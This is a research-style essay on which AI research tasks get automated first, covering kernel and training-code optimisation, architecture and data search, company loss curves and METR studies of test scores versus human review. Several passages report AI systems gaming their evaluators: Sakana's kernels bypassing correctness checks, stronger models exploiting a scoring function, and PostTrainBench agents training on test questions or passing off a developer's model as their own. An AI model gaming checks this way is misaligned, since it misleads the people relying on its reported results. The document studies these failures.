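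The Linux stage shows how an evaluator can make a task easier to divide. At first every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' work. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, for most of the Linux files and Claude's compiler for a random selection of the rest. When a build failed, the fault had to be in the files Claude's compiler had handled, so the agents could work on different bugs. However, the finished compiler produced slower programs than GCC does with its optimisations switched off. Claude had automated a large engineering job that had excellent tests, but it had not advanced compiler optimisation.

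### Faster training code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an optimisation test that the company repeats every time it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 reached an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

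The score of 52 depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. If someone had first made that code ten times faster, the same final program would have scored about 5. Anthropic therefore warns against treating the figure as a real-world training speed-up and puts more weight on the comparison between models, which all began with the same code. That comparison shows a very large improvement within a year, but it probably overstates progress on code that experts have already tuned, such as the Gemini kernel, where a 23% gain was large enough to announce.

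Claude worked alone in Anthropic's test, but *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a pilot in which people worked with AI. The researchers randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active human time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further on new data. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

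This ratio compares two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. The pilot also covered only one task. But unlike Anthropic's test, it measures how much human time a better model saves. The people in the pilot still had hours of work to do, even though a timer could score the task.

The NanoGPT Speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. Entrants may change the model's design and training method as well as its kernels, so the contest covers more than pure efficiency work. When METR classified the human and AI contributions in April 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records since May 2024 and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Only four records in the contest's official history came from AI agents.

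That is a small share for a task that can be scored cheaply and automatically, with little room for dispute. This is partly because many of the records date from before agents could do this kind of work. Newer models also seem to be much better at it. METR tests models before release on a constrained version, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. It judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of the model's performance in this test (METR, 2026).

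### A speed-up that came from a faulty evaluator

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that searched for faster kernels. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over common PyTorch operations. Outside users who ran the kernels soon found that some of the gains were false, and one user measured a kernel running at about a third of the original's speed. Sakana AI then acknowledged that its system had exploited memory in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company apologised and began revising its results and strengthening the evaluator.

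The case fits poorly with a simple version of the forecast, because kernel work is supposed to have one of the best evaluators in AI research. But the error lasted only days, because anyone with a suitable chip could run the published kernels and time them again. An equally serious error in a claim about the safety of a future model might take years to discover.

Searches can also make a small flaw in an evaluator much worse, because a single program that exploits the flaw to get a very high score can become the parent of many others. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, added a second AI agent that reads each program after scoring and rejects any that exploit the scoring function. They tested the system on a geometry problem, fitting 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, and found that more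 capable models cheated more often.

This evidence comes from one problem and a few models, but if the pattern holds, an evaluator that works today may fail when developers run the same search with a stronger model. Keeping a task checkable would then take continuing effort. The remedy also reintroduces some judgment, because the second agent has to decide whether a program solves the problem honestly, which no exact test can determine.

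### Why full-scale training runs are costly to check

A change to a full-scale training run is harder to check than a new kernel, even when both would save the same amount of computing. Software can compare a new kernel's outputs with the old one's in seconds, but many training optimisations change the numerical results by design. Lower-precision arithmetic, for example, rounds each calculation more coarsely. The model may learn just as well, or rounding errors may build up and damage it weeks later. Other problems appear only when thousands of chips exchange results.

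A run that uses 10,000 chips for 60 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost $28.8 million, so an optimisation that saves 1% would be worth $288,000. Testing it with 1% of the run's compute would cost the same amount. A fair comparison also needs a second test without the change, so the company would save money overall only if it used the optimisation again in later runs. An automated search that ran a thousand tests of this size would cost $288 million, ten times as much as the run itself, while timing a thousand kernels for a minute each on one chip would cost about $33.

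Searches that need fewer attempts would cost less. Ishibashi and colleagues gave each search the same budget of 40 million tokens and got higher scores by generating fewer programs and spending more thought on each. In the example above, though, even ten tests would cost $2.9 million. Developers can test on small models or short runs instead, but then the score becomes a proxy metric. The Gemini kernel mostly avoided this problem because its new tiles changed how the chip divided the multiplication but not the answer.

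AI already does well with faults in large-scale training that are easy to recognise. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the incident. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Unlike a crash, a fault that makes the model slightly worse may go unnoticed until the training run ends.

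### What people still do

In most of these projects, AI leads the search while people do the work before and after it. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer gives AlphaEvolve task-specific instructions, a starting program and an evaluator before the search begins. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that the user typically provides the evaluator in mathematics too.

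This preparation can take far longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery. Over many months, they had to discover constraints they had not thought to state and find scores that would guide the system towards valid solutions. Kernel engineers usually have an easier start, because existing code defines the correct output. Someone still has to choose which kernel to optimize, and even an excellent search may achieve little if the choice is poor. Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes up 0.1% of training time saves only 0.05% of that time.

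People also approve most results before a company relies on them. TPU designers checked the circuit, and experts reviewed the compiler-generated attention code. Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of its code. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. A retrospective test found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service.

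Autopoiesis goes furthest in removing people from the process. When its search finds a better serving policy, the system installs it without human approval. This is easier to justify for serving than for chip design, because the system can quickly replace a bad policy, while a mistake in a manufactured chip is permanent. How much of a task companies automate therefore depends on how serious an error would be, as well as on the evaluator.

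### The selection problem

Automated search cannot run without an evaluator, so Novikov and colleagues placed tasks that need manual experiments outside AlphaEvolve's scope. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* narrows the scope further to problems with many working solutions, only some of which perform well enough. It advises against using the system to turn a plain description into working code.

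The forecast compares tasks that have good evaluators with tasks that don't, and these systems provide evidence only about the first group. Suppose AI could complete 60% of kernel projects and also 60% of projects that require expert judgment. The forecast would be wrong, but the published record of automated search would look the same, because nobody could have run the search on the projects that require judgment.

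Companies' own tests can have a bias similar to that of the popular benchmarks Wei described. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists six tasks in one internal suite for AI research, including kernels, language-model training and a novel compiler. Software can score this kind of work, so the suite can miss progress on tasks that require judgment.

Success rates are also uncertain for tasks that have evaluators, because companies rarely announce searches that found nothing. AlphaEvolve's mathematical results are an exception. Novikov and colleagues tried it on over 50 open problems, and it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. They also reported four computing results, but not how many other kernels, rules and circuits they had tried. In neighbouring work, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's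 agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks for running trained models.

The record helps to date the first step in the forecast. By mid-2026, AI was routinely leading some kernel and scheduling work under human supervision at Google and Meta, so the forecast's T(kernels, d) for that degree of automation is no later than 2026. Establishing an order also requires dates for architecture and alignment research, which have to come from AI systems that can attempt the work even when no exact score is available.

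## Automated search on architectures, data and training methods

Architecture and data research also have automatic scores, such as pretraining loss and benchmark results. The forecast still places this work in the middle of the automation order, because each score requires a training run and results from small trials don't always hold for large models.

### What a fixed budget buys

Training a language model takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word pieces, in the training data. Researchers often use about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives:

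C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

A model with 100 times as many parameters therefore costs 10,000 times as much to train. The table shows what a team could do with about $167,000 if a chip carries out 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour.

| | 100 million parameters | 10 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per trial | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Time on one chip | 50 minutes | 347 days |
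| Cost per trial | $1.67 | $16,700 |
| Trials in the budget | 100,000 | 10 |

This budget easily covers an AlphaEvolve-style search, which needs thousands of samples, at the smaller model size. At the larger size, the team could try only ten ideas, and the leading companies train much larger models.

Random variation raises the cost further. Two runs of the same design that start from different random weights finish with slightly different losses. If these losses have a standard deviation σ, and the team trains each of two designs n times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For a true improvement δ to be twice the standard error, the team needs:

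n = 8σ²/δ²

When the improvement is as large as the random variation, each of the two options being compared needs 8 runs, so one comparison takes 16. Those runs cost about $27 at the smaller size and $267,000 at the larger one, which is more than the whole budget.

Automated search makes the problem worse because it keeps the best of many scores. If an AI system tries 1,000 changes that make no difference, the luckiest run will look about 3.2 standard deviations better than average. The system can catch this error at the smaller size by repeating its most promising runs a few times, but it has no way to find out with as little compute whether a real improvement will carry over to a bigger model.

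### From small models to large ones

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared several architectures over a range of model sizes in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* and found that the best architecture could change with size. Results can also fail to carry over between research groups. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) re-implemented many published changes to the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, and found that most brought no meaningful improvement.

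Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, suggest a reason the best data filter could depend on model size. A small model has little capacity, so it gains a lot from carefully filtered text. A large model has more capacity, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the model has to be trained on it dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger, less clean collection. A search on small models could therefore choose a filter that harms the large model it was meant for.

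Small trials can also reject good ideas, because some algorithms help only at scale. Davidson (2026) discusses such algorithms in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Patel and Han think much of the value of architecture research comes from scale-dependent improvements. As models grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and many well-known innovations prevent these failures. The failures do not occur in small runs, so scores from those runs do not reflect the benefit of preventing them.

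Muon is an example of an idea that did carry over to larger models. It is an optimiser, the rule that decides how to adjust a model's weights after each batch of data. In 2024 it set an early record in the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest that uses a model of only 124 million parameters. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., 2025) reports that Muon required two changes to work well on larger models, but then needed only about half as much compute as the standard optimiser. The Chinese company Moonshot AI modified it again to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. A cheap contest can therefore turn up ideas that matter for frontier models, although people both invented Muon and made it work at scale.

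### Neural architecture search, 2017–2020

Researchers automated the search for architectures years before language models could write code. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Zoph and Le trained a small network to write descriptions of image classifiers. Software trained each classifier, measured its accuracy on held-out images, and used that accuracy as the network's reward. The search trained 12,800 classifiers on 800 graphics processors.

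Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2018) then searched on small images for a building block and stacked copies of it into a larger network for ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. The larger network was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the best human-designed architecture and used less computation. A block chosen with a test that takes little computation therefore also worked on a test that takes much more. In language, So, Liang and Le (2019) used evolutionary search to find the Evolved Transformer, which matched a large version of the original Transformer with 37.6% fewer parameters.

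People designed most of the architectures that developers went on to use, including the Transformer. Architecture searches mostly combined components that people had chosen, so they could rearrange known ideas but rarely find a new one. To save compute, many later methods scored candidates without fully training them, which made the scores less accurate. Li and Talwalkar (2019) found that a simple random search did about as well as a leading method, so the human choice of components may explain much of the success of these searches.

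This history counts against the strongest version of the forecast, that a good evaluator is enough for automation. Image classification had an automatic score and plenty of investment, but automation still stalled for years because no automated system could propose good ideas. Language models can edit any part of a training program and draw on the published literature, so the same kind of evaluator may now be much more useful.

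### Experiments run by AI

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system in which language models propose an architecture, write the code, train the model and analyse the result before the next attempt. The system worked on linear attention, a family of methods that need less computation than the Transformer's standard way of relating words to one another. It ran 1,773 experiments over about 20,000 GPU-hours and found 106 architectures that the paper counts as state of the art.

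The search used models of about 20 million parameters, and the team retested promising designs at about 340 million. Some gains persisted at this 17-fold increase in size, but the paper does not show that they would persist in commercial models, which are far larger. The score combined loss and benchmark results with a language model's rating of each design, so it was only partly a measurement. Many of the margins over earlier architectures were small, so a few of the 106 designs may have been included because of lucky runs.

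Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, is much simpler. An AI agent edits a single training file, trains a small language model for exactly five minutes and checks its loss on unseen text. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries something else. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour on one chip, or roughly 100 overnight.

Karpathy left an agent to tune his small language model, nanochat, for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Several corrected his oversights, such as a missing scaling factor in the attention calculation. Karpathy then applied the changes to a model with twice as many layers, and all of them still helped. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

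This is good evidence that an AI agent can lead small training experiments, and even an expert's carefully tuned code had room for improvement. There is less evidence that the gains carry over to large training runs. A 1.80-hour run on eight chips uses 14.4 chip-hours, while a 60-day run on 10,000 chips uses 14.4 million, a million times as many. Karpathy showed that the gains held when depth was doubled once, which leaves most of that range untested. A five-minute limit also favours changes that help a model learn quickly at the start, whether or not they help later.

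Tests based on the NanoGPT Speedrun show how recently AI became capable of this work. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), Zhao, Magka and colleagues asked agents to reproduce past records, each time starting from the previous record's code. The agents struggled even when detailed hints explained the improvement. By late 2026, METR was reporting large gains on its own version of the contest. However, newer models may have seen the winning ideas in public code or papers, as a summary on 4o4-ai points out. An agent that recalls a published trick can speed up training without doing any research. Researchers don't check in either test whether the agents' improvements help larger models.

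PostTrainBench covers the next stage of training, in which developers turn a pretrained model into one that follows instructions and solves problems. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a small pretrained model, one H100 chip and ten hours. The agent had to raise the model's score on a given benchmark, such as one testing mathematics or calls to outside software, and could choose the data and methods. The best agent's models averaged 23.2% across the benchmarks, compared with 51.1% for the versions the models' developers had released.

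The developers had far more time and compute, so the gap doesn't show what an agent could do with equal resources. Agents could already beat the developers on narrow goals. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought one of Google's small Gemma models to 89% on a test of function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version, though Google had also trained its version for many other tasks. The agents tested have since been surpassed, and the best agents of late 2026 would probably do much better.

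PostTrainBench also shows that benchmark scores are easier to game than pretraining loss on a private text. Some agents trained their models on the test questions, and others downloaded a version of the model that the developer had already trained and submitted it as their own. The researchers could detect these tricks and count the runs as failures, but only by looking for them. The agents also worked only on models of up to about 4 billion parameters, and nobody tested their recipes on larger ones.

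### Choosing data automatically

The same kind of search works for data, sometimes without a language model to direct it. RegMix (Liu, Zheng et al., 2024) trains 512 models of 1 million parameters each on different mixtures of sources, such as web pages, books and code. It then fits a formula that predicts the loss from the mixture and picks the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. When used to train a model 1,000 times larger, that mixture beat 63 others tested at the same size. Training all the small models took about 2% as much compute as one training run of the large model.

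Here the gain did carry over to a much larger model, but that model had only 1 billion parameters, and people had chosen the sources. In a broader test, *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Tai and colleagues trained models on 25 datasets at several sizes. The ranking at 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better at 1 billion in about 80% of comparisons. Eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes did no better for the compute they used.

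An 80% success rate makes small trials useful for discarding poor datasets, but a company would still want larger tests before spending $100 million on a run. The rate also covers less than a sevenfold increase in model size. If a similar rate held up to the largest models, data selection would be nearly checkable, and its automation might follow soon after that of kernel work.

Patel and Han tried to separate the contribution of data from that of model design between 2019 and 2025. They took one public training recipe and one public dataset from each year and trained models on combinations of them. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because pretraining loss would not be comparable across models trained on such different data. Better data gave the same results with 12.0 times less compute, while better model design gave them with 3.7 times less. The two kinds of improvement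 were largely independent, so a newer dataset helped an old recipe about as much as it helped a new recipe.

Each of their runs used at most 10^19 operations, about seven hours on the chip in the example above. They warn that data may matter less in larger models, for the reasons they give about filtering and stability. They also left out synthetic data, which AI companies use widely. Still, they cite Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data look like something an automated researcher could find by changing the data, training a model and seeing how it does. If so, data work may be automated before the parts of architecture research that only matter at full scale, even though the forecast groups the two together.

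### OpenAI's loss record

Academic experiments can't show what happens inside the companies with the largest models, and those companies rarely publish their training results. OpenAI made an exception in November 2026, when its chief scientist released the pretraining losses of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The paper proposes that AI companies use pretraining loss to agree on safety standards.

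OpenAI reports the loss under its other name, log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in a test text, software looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next. It then averages the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(1/T) × Σ ln p

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives average losses of about 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

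*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, compares 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. It fits two straight lines to the models' log-perplexity, with the best-fitting breakpoint in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that point and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast.

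The size of the change depends on how you draw the lines. According to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR estimates it at four to ten times. All of these estimates imply a large change, but the steep part is based on less than a year of data and only a few models.

### Why the loss might have fallen faster

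Part of the change could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve, but is concerned that the published figures may not correct for a change in OpenAI's tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress at that point. The curve before 2026 would then look flatter than it should, exaggerating the contrast with 2026.

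Using code as the test text could also skew the results, since newer models train on more code and could improve on it faster than on other writing. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, calculated log-perplexity for 19 downloadable models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text. The three sets of results agreed closely, which makes the choice of code less worrying, though OpenAI's models could differ.

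A simpler explanation is that OpenAI caught up after a long delay. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, human researchers had accumulated improvements that they could not use until they fixed the scaling problem. OpenAI could then apply them all and also train on computing power it had acquired in the meantime. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up at least once more.

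gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and faults Cotra and Denain for leaving it out. The record fits it well. Mowshowitz notes that log-perplexity barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A long plateau followed by a sudden drop is what a backlog would produce. A drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 over about three and a half years averages roughly 0.04 a year, which is twice the old slope but only about a quarter of the new one.

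Extra compute alone would not normally produce a lasting acceleration, because under standard scaling laws each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the last. Extra compute could produce a one-time drop if OpenAI suddenly used several years' growth in hardware. Raschka asks for the most useful missing figure, the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. If log-perplexity fell sharply at a given level of compute, better algorithms or data must have caused it. If it fell only as fast as compute grew, there would be little research progress to explain.

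AI could also have done some of the research, such as helping to fix the pretraining problems or testing ideas from the backlog. That would fit the timing, because coding agents improved greatly in late 2025 and 2026, and gw's account doesn't rule it out. But a loss curve doesn't show who produced the results. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. If AI had already taken over this research at OpenAI, he would probably describe the avalanche as under way.

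### Loss and capability

If automated research had made AI progress several times faster overall, other measures should show it too. METR sees no matching acceleration in its own capability index or in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Techkoll describes a possible reason from a METR note of December 2026. Besides pretraining loss, models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for example to reason through a problem, and this skill can improve while pretraining loss stays flat. OpenAI may have made most of its gains in reasoning until 2025 and in pretraining after that, so total capability rose steadily.

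The scores of the company's older models support this account. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the following scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but o3 is much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. An automated search that minimised pretraining loss would have selected GPT-4.5 over o3. Pretraining loss is therefore close to an exact evaluator for pretraining, but only a proxy metric for the finished model. Ivanov's data support this, since capability among downloadable models with the same log-perplexity still rose by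 6.9 points a year, about half the rate for the best downloadable models overall.

The evaluator for architecture research is weaker than it first appears. To know whether a new design makes a better product, a company may have to pretrain a model, train it further with reinforcement learning and then test it on long tasks. Each step adds cost, and the last two use benchmarks that a model can learn to game.

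### Anthropic's loss record

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, includes Anthropic's loss curve. Faisal reports that the curve runs from the first Claude model to the latest internal ones. Anthropic and OpenAI use different test data and units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests that the difference may partly come from OpenAI's long plateau, since Anthropic's loss kept falling during those years.

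That is roughly what gw's explanation predicts. A company with no backlog should show a smaller jump, and Anthropic does. But gw's explanation is specific to OpenAI, so it doesn't account for any acceleration at Anthropic. If that acceleration is real, something else must have contributed, such as more compute, better human research or help from AI.

Compute may explain less of Anthropic's progress than outsiders had assumed. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, well below outside estimates, and that better algorithms contributed more than larger training runs. This suggests that the company's research was productive, but it doesn't show how much of that research AI did. METR had much closer access for its study of the company, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)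 explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Companies can also adopt the same technique at different times, which can make an ordinary advance look like a new acceleration. nostalgebraist makes this argument in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's also began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025, and many people credited coding agents. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic had instead reached large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI. The argument concerns capability scores, not pretraining loss, but it is a good reason to check when a company adopted a technique before crediting automation.

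### Whether architecture and data research are ahead of the forecast

Some of this work is already automated. An agent that runs 700 small experiments in two days and keeps the useful changes is leading that part of the research, while a person chooses the goal and checks the result. Such small experiments are checkable, so the forecast is that AI will take them over early. AlphaEvolve's first kernel and scheduling results came perhaps two years before these experiments, though the announcements were less than a year apart.

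The public record contains no comparable case for research at full scale. ASI-Arch stopped at a few hundred million parameters, Karpathy's changes were tested on a model that trains in two hours, and agents in PostTrainBench worked on small models that other people had pretrained. The OpenAI and Anthropic records come from full-scale models, but we can't use them to date the automation of architecture research because delayed human work and larger runs could have produced much of the same curve. They are weak evidence that AI has begun to help with this research, and they provide no evidence that AI leads it.

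The next year of data should help show whether human catch-up caused most of the fall. If it did, OpenAI's curve should flatten during 2027 as the backlog runs out, unless the company keeps increasing compute unusually fast. If log-perplexity instead keeps falling by about 0.15 a year at similar levels of compute, the catch-up explanation will look much less likely. Even then, no one could say that AI had taken over the research unless OpenAI published who or what proposed the main changes, and who decided which of them to try at full scale.

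## The same models tested on checkable tasks and on judgment tasks

Testing the same model on both checkable tasks and judgment tasks avoids some of the problems of comparing company records. Differences in size or general ability can't explain why a model does better on one kind of task than the other. But its developer may have trained it far more on checkable tasks, so these tests can't fully separate the effects of evaluators and investment.

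### Faster progress on automatically scored tests

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the pace of progress on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, and METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

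The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well each predicted the next six months of results. Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML V2. Two straight lines best described the other three records, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

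The timing fits the forecast, because developers began using much more reinforcement learning at about the time reasoning models arrived. But within a few months of that change, they also began letting models use more computing power per answer, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

Epoch AI cautions that the three measures focus on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers and companies have worked hard to improve their models. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up. None of the four measures tests judgment, so the analysis can't show whether progress on judgment tasks is slower, which the forecast also needs.

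WeirdML V2 fits the forecast less well. Software scores its answers too, but a single straight line described its results over time, with no detected acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. If so, automatic scoring did not speed up progress without training aimed at that kind of task, as the investment explanation predicts. But the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

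### Level and rate

A developer's models can lag on judgment tasks in level, by scoring lower on them at a given date, or in rate, by improving on them more slowly. Suppose that over a year the models' scores rise from 40% to 60% on checkable tasks and from 20% to 40% on judgment tasks. The models lag by 20 points in level at both dates but do not lag in rate, and they reach 40% on judgment tasks a year after reaching it on checkable tasks. If the judgment score rises only to 30%, the gap widens to 30 points and the delay grows to more than a year.

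If models perform better on checkable tasks than on judgment tasks, that is enough for checkable tasks to be automated first, as the forecast predicts. How fast models improve on each kind of task determines whether judgment tasks follow soon afterwards or fall further behind.

### The same code, scored by tests and by people

METR has twice compared automatic tests with human review of the same AI-written code. These comparisons keep the model and the task fixed and change only the evaluator.

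In the earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 programming tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each. METR ran tests that those developers had written and the model had not seen. The model passed 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

METR staff also read one submission for each of 15 tasks and judged that the project could accept none of them without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three also had poor documentation. The staff estimated that a person would take an average of 26 minutes to fix a passing submission, about a third of the average time for doing the whole task.

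Four submissions are early evidence of a gap but too few to measure it. If half of all test-passing submissions were good enough to accept, a sample of four would still contain no acceptable ones about 6% of the time. METR also thought that agents might be improving on documentation and code quality about as fast as on core functions, but from a lower starting point. The study could not test this because it covered only one model.

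In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. Four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written code changes for 95 problems. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change into the project, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

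Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The reviewers approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with a raw rate of 34% therefore scored 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 points lower with reviewers than on the automatic tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

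The 68% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes, and METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty. The true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%. Based on METR's published averages, the gap would be about 16 points at the lower rate and 30 at the higher one, so it would still be substantial.

The automatic score also rose faster than the reviewers' score, by 9.6 points a year, but this result depends heavily on which data are used. The table gives METR's estimates with their standard errors. A negative rate means the reviewers' score rose faster.

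| Data included | Gap in level (points) | Gap in rate (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 ± 2.7 | 9.6 ± 5.5 |
| Only models that led when released | 20.6 ± 3.0 | 4.1 ± 12.1 |
| Sphinx project only | 23.3 ± 4.1 | 21.4 ± 7.6 |
| scikit-learn project only | 18.3 ± 4.6 | −12.1 ± 10.0 |

The gap in level is similar in every row, but the gap in rate changes sign between rows, so METR treats the difference in rate as only suggestive. The study is good evidence that tests overstate how much usable code a model writes, but weak evidence that the overstatement grows over time.

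A yes-or-no decision can also hide progress. Reviewers approved hardly any more of Claude Opus 4's changes than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. But on many problems where the older model had failed the tests, Opus 4 wrote working code that reviewers rejected only for its quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality.

Some of the gap may have little to do with judgment. Human review is stricter than the benchmark's tests, and a stricter standard lowers scores even when software could apply it. In the August study, three of the four submissions that passed the tests had errors in formatting, style rules or data types, which ordinary programming tools can find. A developer could add those tools to the evaluator and train on the result. Other complaints, such as needlessly long or hard-to-maintain code, would be harder to turn into a score.

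The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code. The models in both studies are now well behind the best available, so the gap could be quite different in late 2026.

### METR's November 2026 evaluation

METR's original time-horizon tasks could not show much about judgment. METR's first paper on time horizons, quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, describes them all as automatically scorable. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are also self-contained and well specified, and the people who provide the comparison times have little prior knowledge of the project. An employee who knows a company's code well might finish a similar task much sooner.

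By early 2026 METR's tasks had also become too easy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to narrow that range, and it had often estimated, rather than measured, how long those tasks would take a person.

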